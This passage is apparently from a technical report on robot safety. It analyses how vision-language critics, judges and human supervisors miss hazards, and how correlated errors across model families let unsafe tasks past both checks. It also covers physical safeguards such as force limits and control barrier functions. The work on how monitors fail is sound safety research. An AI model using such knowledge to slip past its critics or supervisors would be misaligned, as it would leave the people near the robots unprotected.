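The second version, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, relies even more on generated material. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scenarios, Imagen makes pictures, and Google's Veo 3 makes short videos of situations becoming dangerous. An optional critic model reviews the scenarios and sends them back for improvement. The process resembles AutoRT's, except that it produces test questions.

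Jindal and colleagues also strengthened the human input. Five people judged each injury scenario and each video, and the team discarded questions on which the raters disagreed too much. They took more scenarios from hospital reports and drew on industrial safety standards for rules about payloads, grippers and other physical limits. They also discarded videos that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics, which improves the remaining questions but removes hazards that Veo can't depict. Filtering out disagreement removes borderline cases, and AutoRT's results suggest that a critic may be least reliable on those.

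GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all identified the likeliest injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. On videos, accuracy dropped by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude, but by less for Gemini. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the prompts for the videos and a Google model generated them. It may also be better at video, and Jindal and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on very different amounts of it. Testing the models on filmed scenes, or on videos from another company's generator, would help to separate these explanations.

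The results on still pictures are evidence against the idea that models do better on tests made by their own family. Models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight, and they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues break down the errors of the two top performers by type. These were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, although Google's Imagen had made the pictures. In one example, all three companies' leading models chose an unsafe place to grip an object whose weight was off-centre, so changing the model family would not have prevented the error.

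Google DeepMind also trains its robot models on this kind of material. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER, after training on questions like those in the first ASIMOV benchmark, scored about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the second version, Jindal and colleagues made 200 more pictures with the method that had produced the test and used them to train a later robot model, which then broke the limits less often than any other major model. People had labelled the training pictures, so the model wasn't simply learning Gemini's opinions. But the improvement may be smaller on hazards that never appear in pictures made this way.

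*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes work on automatic red-teaming, in which software continually searches for weaknesses in the company's robot models. Such a search could find failures that a fixed test misses. But if a Gemini model invents the attacks, the search may miss the same hazards as the rules do.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests a model that directs a robot by giving commands to a separate action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the directing model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close, hold back tasks the action model probably can't do, and ask for help when a scene is unclear. The earlier versions tested such decisions about actions less directly.

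Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the newest reasoning model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other frontier models. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind nevertheless tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

### When a model labels success for the next policy

The same problem can arise after the robot moves. A VLM may judge whether an attempt succeeded, as in Tether, and developers may then train the next policy on the attempts it accepted. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 now judges success from video, so it can catch spills and slips during a task. They present this as a way for the robot to decide whether to retry a step or move on. They don't report using the verdicts to select training data, and they don't measure how a wrong verdict affects a later policy.

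Suppose the labeller accepts 10% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. At AutoRT's 82% success rate for teleoperation, about 2% of the accepted recordings would be failures. That share would be 29% at the picking script's 21% success rate and 69% at RT-2's 4.7%. The share rises, even though the labeller is equally accurate each time, because a robot that is bad at the task produces far more failures for it to accept.

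Consistent labelling errors teach the robot a particular mistake, while random ones mostly add noise to the training data. For example, suppose a robot tries 100 times to put a cup on a shelf. It places the cup safely in 20 attempts, leaves it balanced on the edge in 10, and plainly fails in 70. If the labeller always counts the edge placements as successes, it accepts 30 attempts. A new policy that copies them perfectly will put the cup down safely two thirds of the time and leave it on the edge one third of the time.

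This is a real improvement, from 20% to 67%, but the same labeller will report 100%. Further rounds of training won't remove the remaining failures, because the labeller accepts every one. If balancing the cup on the edge is easier for the robot, later policies may do it more often. A safety test from the same family might not detect the problem either, if its models also classify the cup as safely placed.

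## How much a critic from another model family adds

If the first labeller always accepts the cup on the edge of the shelf, a VLM from another developer might reject it. The second model helps only if it judges such cases differently, and models trained separately by different companies can still share blind spots. Researchers have compared the mistakes of many models from different families, mostly on exam questions, photographs and calculations. None of these comparisons covered decisions about whether a robot should attempt a task. Because answering questions is a different job from vetting hazards, the results show how alike the models are in general, but not how many of a robot's hazards two models would both miss.

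### Three measures of overlap

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a useful measure has to discount that agreement. The simplest one looks only at the questions that both models get wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

When two models both answer a four-option question wrong, they will pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they choose among the wrong options at random. A higher rate suggests that both models learned the same falsehood or that one wrong option is especially plausible. This measure doesn't work for critics that can only accept or reject, because there is only one wrong verdict and two critics that are both wrong always agree.

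Error consistency, which earlier researchers used to compare image classifiers with people, also works for verdicts. Let c be the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are u and v and their errors are independent, that share should be e:

e = uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two critics each judge 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 820 tasks. If they are actually both wrong on 50 and both right on 850, the total is 900. Their error consistency is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Because the two critics are equally accurate, this equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

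Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to take account of which wrong answer a model gives and how probable it makes each option. They call the result CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement A. The agreement expected by chance, E, depends on m₁ and m₂, the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer:

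E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Using probabilities rather than just verdicts matters when a critic is close to undecided. If one critic gives "accept" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their verdicts differ although their judgements are almost the same, and the observed agreement is about 50%. If the probabilities are 99% and 51%, the observed agreement is still only about 51%, because the verdicts match but only one critic is confident. Two critics that both give "accept" 99% have an observed agreement of 98%.

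### Agreement on wrong answers across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the first measure to two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, covered 349 models on 12,032 questions.

When two models on HELM were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance. These chance rates are accurate only if all wrong options are equally plausible, which is rarely true, so some of the excess agreement probably comes from the questions.

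Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature contributes. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, but HELM didn't have the data to test this.

According to the published coefficients, when two models are both wrong, they also agree more often if they are more accurate. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises by 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on HELM. On HELM, this makes two strong models from different companies more likely to pick the same wrong answer than two average models from the same company. Strong models are both wrong less often, so they don't necessarily share more errors overall. The questions they still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong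 option or a mistake in the answer key.

Models from different companies may not be different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A robot developer who had paired them as proposer and critic would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the product descriptions.

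### Judges that favour similar models

A critic reads someone else's proposal, whereas the leaderboards compare answers that models gave separately. Goel and colleagues came closer to a critic's job by having nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions were right, without showing them the correct answers. The questions covered 14 subjects. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form and used those answers to measure accuracy and CAPA.

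The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, which the researchers call affinity bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between score and similarity was 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

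As with most apparent self-preference, the bias may arise because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would also give, and similar models give those answers more often. It need not reflect a preference for a familiar style. Either way, using a different model as the critic is not enough, because even a model from another company may share the proposer's mistake.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overstated the accuracy of most models weaker than the judge, because it counted wrong answers they shared with the judge as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. A company that picks its second critic by how often candidates agree with the first will therefore tend to pick the candidate that adds least.

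### Seventeen vision-language models

A robot's critic also has to interpret images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from 8 families on three sets of questions about images. VQAv2 covers ordinary photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the picture, and GQA covers objects and how they relate.

On VQAv2, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. It was 0.59 and 0.46 on TextVQA, and 0.73 and 0.58 on GQA. Changing the family therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.14, but most of it remained.

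The study's family boundaries are imperfect. Some pairs within a family were near copies, such as one Molmo model run with two prompts, and these probably raised the within-family average. But Bugaud counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of the pairs across families came from one developer. Comparing only one distinct model from each company might give different figures.

Bugaud summarised the overlap as an effective number of voters. This was 2.86 on VQAv2, meaning the 17 models' errors varied about as much as those of three independent models. Keeping only the best model from each family made little difference to a vote weighted by accuracy: the eight remaining models scored 86.63% on VQAv2, compared with 86.70% for all 17. The best model alone scored 86.29%. On GQA, the vote did slightly worse than the best model.

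On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the vote was always wrong although the best model was right about 79% of the time. The vote could not have been right, because Bugaud chose only questions where, among other conditions, the majority picked the wrong answer. The size of the group is more informative, because these are questions on which adding voters to the best model did harm. The group made up 1.5% of the questions on TextVQA and 6.5% on GQA.

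One cause is that large families have too many votes. Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, so a mistake they shared started with five votes. Family-level voting corrects this by having the models in each family vote among themselves, then giving each family a single vote weighted by its accuracy. On the 2.5% of questions where the ordinary vote always failed, this raised accuracy from 0 to 26%. The new vote was still wrong on most of them, which suggests that the mistakes were usually not confined to one large family.

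Overall, family-level voting lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on VQAv2 and 0.60 on TextVQA, and raised it by 0.16 on GQA. On VQAv2 it corrected 375 wrong answers but made 404 correct ones wrong. Giving each family one vote reduces the influence of repeated mistakes, but it also gives more influence to weak models. Phi-4, for example, was right only 46% of the time on TextVQA and had a family vote to itself. Reducing the weight of large families without making all families equal raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.17 to 0.31 points.

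A robot that lets any critic veto a task doesn't need family-level voting, because five similar critics can't outvote a sixth that objects.

### What two partly correlated models are worth

A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an effective number of models. If n models have errors of equal variance, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is the same as for this many independent models:

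effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With Bugaud's correlations for VQAv2, two models from one family count as 2/1.67, or about 1.20, independent models, and two from different families count as 2/1.53, or about 1.31. Changing the family adds about a tenth of an independent model. Each further model adds less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. That limit is about 1.9 at a correlation of 0.53.

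For all 17 models, the formula gives about 1.8 at that correlation, well below Bugaud's 2.86. The two numbers measure different things, and neither counts safety checks. Bugaud's number describes how widely the models' errors spread in different directions. If every pair of models had the same correlation r, it would equal n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), which is always higher than the formula's result because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

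The survey formula assumes that the models are equally variable, that one correlation fits every pair, and that the system averages their answers. A robot's critics veto tasks instead of averaging. If two critics miss shares p and q of unsafe tasks, and their misses have correlation r, then:

joint miss rate = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The earlier covariance formula can be written in terms of the correlation r. Suppose each critic misses 10% of unsafe tasks. With Bugaud's VQAv2 correlations, 7.0% of unsafe tasks would get past both critics if they came from the same family, and 5.8% if they came from different families. Replacing the second critic with one from another family would stop about 13 more of every 1,000 unsafe tasks.

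### Newer models and other subjects

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 across families. The correlation falls as the models become less closely related, as a designer would hope, but moving from one family to several lowers it by only 0.05.

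Liu also measured how often four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from a school mathematics competition, but it happened on 3.0% of graduate science questions, 4.0% of olympiad mathematics problems and 14.3% of general-knowledge questions. When the four models agreed on a science question, they were right only 77% of the time. In several of these shared errors, every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. The panel's accuracy across all the science questions was 37%, which is low for models of this generation, so the test set-up may have lowered their scores.

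Liu's model of these unanimous errors extends the earlier derivation to larger panels. Let d be the probability that a model gets a particular question wrong, and let s be the probability that a wrong model chooses the most tempting wrong answer. For M models:

probability of the same wrong answer from all = sᴹ × E[dᴹ]

Here E is the average over questions, and d follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape Liu sets from the models' accuracy and correlation. If there are many possible wrong answers, the models' errors are spread among them and s is well below 1. With an accept-or-reject verdict, s is exactly 1, so the formula gives the joint miss rate and a panel loses part of the advantage it has on open questions.

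The table applies this model to critics that each miss 10% of unsafe tasks, where any one critic can veto a task. The correlations come from question answering, so only the comparison between rows is likely to carry over to a robot, and even that may not.

| Relationship between critics | Source of correlation | Correlation | Joint misses, two critics | Joint misses, four critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
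| Same model asked again | Liu | 0.68 | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Same family | Liu | 0.52 | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Different families | Liu | 0.47 | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| Same family, with images | Bugaud | 0.67 | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Different families, with images | Bugaud | 0.53 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Independent errors | Hypothetical | 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it would be 100% for any question that only one model failed.

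The models also grouped by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document that the models didn't have.

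Forecasting gives the highest correlation, but some of it reflects how hard the future is to predict for any forecaster. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Under this definition, two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome they share.

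### Evidence of lower overlap

Other results are more encouraging. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Tekin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared popular open VLMs on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. It describes the error correlations between different architectures as low and reports that the high ones were among models with the same architecture.

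These results may differ from Bugaud's because the questions differ. VQAv2 questions are about ordinary scenes, where errors often come from the picture, such as when an object is hidden. College questions also test subject knowledge, and the models had different strengths. The model that led in psychology came third in electronics. Errors will also be less correlated when models guess on questions they can't answer. Vetting an office task is closer to VQAv2 in what the critic must see, but applying rules about weight and electricity also takes some knowledge.

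Tekin and colleagues also trained a program to combine the models' output probabilities. It beat the best single VLM by about 8% on MMMU and could sometimes find the right answer when most of the models were wrong. Bugaud's trained method for choosing among candidate answers did better than any fixed voting rule, with gains of 0.61 to 2.45 points. A robot developer could train a similar combiner, but would need many tasks with reliable safety labels. The combiner could also learn to overrule a critic that was right about a rare hazard.

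*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from different companies, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 everyday calculations. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The paper concludes that the models complement each other because, although they often fail on the same problems, they make different kinds of mistake.

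That range is not much lower than Bugaud's average of 0.53 across families. About 35% of the errors were in rounding or precision, such as giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. These are probably more random than a false belief about what is safe. Most of the authors work for the company whose online calculators supplied the correct answers, and the paper recommends handing calculations to dedicated software. This doesn't invalidate the correlations, but it is a reason to want independent replication.

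### Checking another family's answers

In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that checking improved the accepted answers most when the checker came from a different model family. Checking by another model in the same family came second, and self-checking helped little.

Lu and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how similar two models' written solutions were. Across 108 pairs from different families, a verifier whose own solutions resembled the solver's was more likely to accept a wrong answer, and checking helped less. Similarity had the same effect on wrong acceptances in 24 pairs from the same family. This suggests choosing a verifier by how it solves problems, with the family name as a rough guide. The study treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so its cross-family comparison includes some closely related models.

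After training for reasoning, Qwen models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking models from other families. A capable reasoning model may therefore be worse at vetting its own plans than those of a model from another family.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats each time it answers. Its experiments used a second model to help detect wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Among models of similar size, one from another series worked better than one from the Qwen series. Within a series, larger models worked better. Even models with 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of Qwen2.5-7B, improved on the standard method. A robot's second critic may therefore not have to be as large as its planner.

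Liu compared three ways of choosing among 12 answers that Qwen3-235B had written to each problem: having the model score its own answers, taking the most common one, or having four models each solve the problem and following their most common answer. On the 30 problems of one mathematics competition, self-scoring was right 30% of the time, the most common of the 12 answers 37%, and the four-model vote 57%. No method could have exceeded 57%, because the remaining problems had no right answer among the 12. On graduate science questions, the figures were 26%, 33% and 36%, although 53% of the questions had a right answer among the 12.

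The panel's success in mathematics could have come partly from stronger members, so Liu also compared groups of equal size and average accuracy. Groups of different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the same competition. The small gain in science is more relevant to a robot, because a panel can't supply a fact that none of its models has learned.

### Choosing a critic for a robot

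These results favour a strong VLM from another developer as the second critic, but the benefit of changing family is modest and can't make up for a large loss of ability. Suppose the first critic misses 10% of unsafe tasks. If a second critic from the same family also misses 10%, then at Bugaud's correlations both would miss the same 7.0% of unsafe tasks. With a second critic from another family that misses 15%, that figure would be 7.2%, which is slightly worse. An outside critic that misses 12% would still be a better choice than the one from the same family.

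The developer should also find out what the outside model is built on. Many products are built on another company's model, and two VLMs with different language models may use the same image encoder. A newer version of the planner's model may be more accurate, but it probably shares much of the planner's training. Where documentation is missing, as it often is for commercial models, the developer can compare the candidate models' mistakes on the same questions. Such a comparison can plainly reveal a hidden similarity, as it did with the Google and Writer models.

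The critic's inputs matter at least as much as who made it. It needs the camera image, because a text-only critic can't recover what the description leaves out. It also needs the rules and the robot's physical limits. It shouldn't see the first critic's verdict, and it should see the describer's text only after giving its own account of the scene. The models in Liu's panel never saw each other's work.

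A critic should list the objects, people and hazards near the task as well as give a verdict. If two critics only accept or reject, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, and a joint miss looks exactly like a correct acceptance. If they also give lists, software can compare the two, as it could with the describer's, and when they differ, stop a task that both critics would have accepted. But Zhang found that the joint errors of pairs of VLMs were concentrated on questions where neither model's answer depended much on the relevant part of the image, so both lists may contain the same mistake.

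The second critic could also list hazards before it reads the constitution. A model from another family might mention a hazard that the rules don't cover, such as a swollen battery. It might also raise many trivial concerns, and the developer would have to decide which ones justify rejecting a task.

### When two critics disagree

Rejecting every disputed task gives each critic a veto. This is the safest automatic response, but it rejects more acceptable tasks as the number of critics grows. In Manrique and colleagues' study, all 15 models answered correctly on only 31% of the questions, and all 15 answered wrongly on only 1.6%. If the questions had been tasks and each wrong answer a wrong verdict, 15 critics with vetoes would have missed very few unsafe tasks and rejected about 69% of the acceptable ones.

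AutoRT's ordinary test gives a rough idea of the trade-off in adding a second critic. Its critic accepted 14 of 31 unsuitable tasks and rejected 28 of 228 acceptable ones. Suppose a second critic from another family has the same error rates, and the correlation between the two critics' errors is 0.53 for both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Unsuitable tasks accepted | Acceptable tasks rejected | Tasks sent to a person |
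|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| Two critics, software rejects disputed tasks | About 10 | About 40 | 0 |
| Two critics, a person decides disputed tasks correctly | About 10 | About 16 | About 30 |

If tasks on which the critics disagree are rejected automatically, the second critic stops about 4 more unsuitable tasks but also rejects about 12 more acceptable ones. Asking a person to decide the disputed tasks instead saves about 23 acceptable ones, but stops no more unsuitable ones. Both critics approve the 10 unsuitable tasks that remain, so the person doesn't review them. If the person wrongly approves any disputed tasks, more than 10 unsuitable tasks will be accepted.

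Automatic rejection usually does little harm in AutoRT-style collection, because other tasks will remain on the list. This is less certain in scripted picking, which starts with only three proposals. False rejections do more harm when they follow a pattern. If one critic mistakes every clear plastic cup for glass and rejects it as fragile, the robot will collect no examples with clear cups, and a policy trained on its data may handle them badly. A person can review the rejected tasks from time to time and correct such a pattern, without answering questions while the robots are working.

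Asking a person makes more sense when the task has value in itself, such as a request from someone in the office, or when every proposal in a useful scene is disputed. If 30 tasks were disputed across AutoRT's 64 scenes, someone already supervising several robots would get a question in about every second scene. The software could ask less often by trying tasks that both critics accept and asking only when there are none. It should show the person the live scene and both critics' reasons along with the task text.

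A third model is a cheaper way to settle disagreements between critics, and Liu tested a version of this for question answering. Two models answered first, and the software consulted two more only if they disagreed. On one set of mathematics questions, this took an average of 2.2 calls per problem and was no less accurate than asking all four models every time. On the hardest sets, the first two models disagreed on 60% to 70% of questions. For a robot, letting a third model overrule a rejection replaces each critic's veto with a majority vote. If the third model makes the same mistake as the critic that accepted the task, the two will outvote the critic that correctly rejected it.

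The critics sometimes disagree about what is in the room. If one reports a hand on the table and the other doesn't, both may still accept a different task a few centimetres from the reported hand. After a disagreement like this, the software should reject every task in that scene until it has a new image or a person has checked it.

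## Checks that do not depend on a learned model

If two critics overlook a hand on the table, both will accept a task right beside it. AutoRT's arm would still stop if it pressed hard enough on the hand, because the robots pause whenever the force on a joint exceeds a threshold. The threshold does not depend on what the describer wrote or who trained the critics. It is a non-learned check, a safeguard whose decision comes from fixed logic, physics or hardware, not a trained model.

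When Google DeepMind announced AutoRT, it acknowledged that good prompting and self-critique alone cannot guarantee safety, and described further measures from classical robotics. These measures don't rely on a language model, but they do rely on things such as a sensor or a person's judgement earlier in the day, and some can fail on the same cases as the critic.

### AutoRT's physical guardrails

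| Safeguard | What triggers it | Model errors it survives | Harms it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-force threshold | Too much force on a joint | Any error that ends in a hard push or a heavy lift | Cuts, spills, and the first moment of an impact |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Any error that the person notices in time | Harm that is faster than the person, or that nobody notices |
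| Driving bounds | The robot's position relative to a fixed box on the map | Any error about what lies outside the box | Anything that happens inside the box |
| Removal of unsafe objects | Staff find the object and take it away | Failure to recognise that object | Objects that arrive later or look harmless to staff |

The force threshold could correct a mistake that the proposer and the critic are likely to share. Both have to guess from an object's name whether it is heavier than a book. Once the arm starts to lift, the joints carry the real load, so a suitable threshold would stop the lift if the object were too heavy, even if both models had misjudged its weight. Ahn and colleagues don't publish the threshold, and it may be too high to enforce the book rule.

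A force threshold gives weak protection against sharp objects, which the critic can also miss. For example, a threshold of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, allows a pressure of 0.5 megapascals over a square centimetre of blunt plastic, but 50 megapascals over a square millimetre of blade. If "pick utensil" turns out to mean a knife, the critic has missed the hazard, and the arm can cut someone without reaching the threshold. The covariance between the two checks' misses can therefore be positive even though the threshold contains no model.

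The threshold also acts late, because it triggers only after contact and a moving arm takes time to stop. If the arm has trapped a hand against a table, a pause may leave the hand trapped. Pouring a drink over a keyboard takes so little force that the threshold would never trigger.

Removing dangerous objects beforehand is the earliest check, so the describer can't misname a knife that is no longer in the room. AutoRT's staff also brought in more than a hundred objects, including plastic toys and soda cans. They scattered some of them around the buildings and swapped them every day, so people had chosen some of what the robots handled. But the offices were in use, and anyone could leave a pair of scissors in a room after staff had cleared it. The people who clear a room may also have the same idea of danger as the people who wrote the constitution. If neither group thinks of swollen batteries,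 the written rules and the physical search will both miss them.

The driving bounds depend least on anyone's judgement during operation. They were the only part of the code the team changed for each new environment. A box on a map keeps a robot away from a staircase whether or not the VLM recognises stairs, as long as the robot knows its position. The box does not protect a visitor who walks into it.

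### The supervisor

At least one person had to keep all the robots in line of sight unless the team had barricaded the workspace. A barricade keeps people away from the arm even if every model fails to detect them, but it doesn't remove a hazard already inside, such as a bottle of solvent. A supervisor can respond to almost anything, but has to notice it first.

Human review is a separate category from fixed logic and trained models. Operators rejected the 14 unsuitable tasks that AutoRT's critic missed after reading each one, just before they were due to carry it out themselves. Ahn and colleagues describe this kind of check only for human demonstrations, about 4% of the episodes. In the rest, a supervisor could stop the arm, but the paper doesn't describe anyone approving the task first.

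AutoRT assigns each supervisor three to five mobile robots, which limits how closely anyone can watch them. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of five robots in turn for three seconds. A dangerous movement that lasts two seconds and starts at a random moment then has a two-thirds chance of beginning and ending while the supervisor is looking at other robots. The chance is 44% with three robots and 79% with eight stationary ones, the most that one person watched. Real supervisors do better because they notice movement from the corner of an eye and look longer at a robot that seems to be in trouble, but they also need time to reach the button.

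Supervisors also steered robots by remote control to collect demonstrations. The team tried to collect these at least as fast as one person working with one robot would, and accepted that the autonomous robots might get help less often. Supervisors sometimes reset scenes by hand too. In a pilot study, the robot spoke a score for how novel each recording was, and the supervisor, who was also supposed to guard against surprises, rearranged the scene to raise the score. This produced more clutter, tables at odd angles and objects on top of chairs.

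Ahn and colleagues don't report how often supervisors stopped a robot or failed to stop one in time, so nobody can calculate how many joint misses the supervisors prevented. The supervisors' misses are unlikely to be independent of the critic's. A supervisor who believes software has already removed the dangerous tasks may watch less closely, and a clear bottle of cleaning fluid can look like water to a person as well as to a VLM.

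### Limits on force, speed and distance

Factories have long used automatic limits that don't depend on anyone watching. The revised ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the international standard for industrial robot applications, now includes most of an earlier specification on robots that work alongside people. A summary by the consultancy IBF Solutions lists three methods for such robots. One of them, hand-guided control, has little relevance to a robot that collects data by itself, because it requires a person to move the arm. The other two could protect people from a robot that has misunderstood its surroundings.

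Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can push or strike. It needs separate limits for a brief knock, after which a person can pull away, and for a clamp that holds part of the body against something. AutoRT's joint threshold is a simple version of this.

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to stop the robot before contact. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and fixed logic slows or stops the robot if the gap becomes too small. The necessary gap is the distance that both of them can cover before the robot is at rest:

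minimum gap = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres during it. With a margin of 0.1 metres for measurement error, the gap between them must be at least 1.2 metres. An arm moving at a quarter of that speed stops sooner with the same brakes and needs less than half a metre. A robot at a busy kitchen counter would therefore have to work slowly or stop often.

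If the monitor treats every unexpected object as a person, it doesn't have to identify objects and can use a laser scanner that measures only distance. If it uses a learned detector to identify people, it may miss the same people the critic misses.

Safety-rated sensors and controls must meet limits on dangerous hardware failures. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, the previous rules required performance level d and a category 3 design. Performance level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and category 3 means that no single fault disables the protection, which usually takes two channels. The new edition drops the category 3 requirement if the probability of dangerous failure is low enough. IBF Solutions says the usual requirement is now the lower level b for robots too weak to pose a significant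 hazard. These ratings describe how reliably the hardware works, not whether an engineer chose the right distance or force.

ISO's approach is hard to apply to a robot that makes up its own tasks. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a whole application, including the objects the robot handles and the program it follows. In ISO's example, a small hot bolt can do more harm than a large box of paper tissues. AutoRT chooses its object and task only after it arrives at a scene, long after engineers would have finished validating the application. They could assess the worst object they expect, but they would first have to predict what the robot might pick up.

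The ISO standard also excludes consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, and hazards from the motion of a mobile platform that carries an arm. An office fleet could borrow the standard's methods, but meeting it would leave some of the fleet's main hazards unaddressed.

### Control barrier functions

A fixed stopping distance is simple but often stricter than necessary. A control barrier function adjusts the limit continuously, so the robot can move freely when it has plenty of room and must brake harder as the room runs out. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy:

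dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall. If h starts above zero and the inequality always holds, h can approach zero but never cross it.

In one dimension, let a robot move towards a fixed obstacle at speed v, at a distance d. Its maximum braking is a, so it needs v²/(2a) to stop. If it must stay 0.2 metres away, a suitable function is:

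h = d − 0.2 − v²/(2a)

Call the robot's acceleration u, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the stopping distance changes at rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the inequality gives:

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

In an example with a speed of 1 metre per second, a maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared and an α of 2 per second, the stopping distance is 0.25 metres.

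| Distance to obstacle | h | Commands allowed at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.55 m | Accelerate at up to 0.2 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.15 m | Brake at 1.4 m/s² or harder |
| 0.45 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 2 m/s² |

From the last position, full braking stops the robot exactly 0.2 metres from the obstacle. A learned policy can request any acceleration, and the filter replaces an unsafe request with the closest safe one. The replacement does not depend on why the policy made the request.

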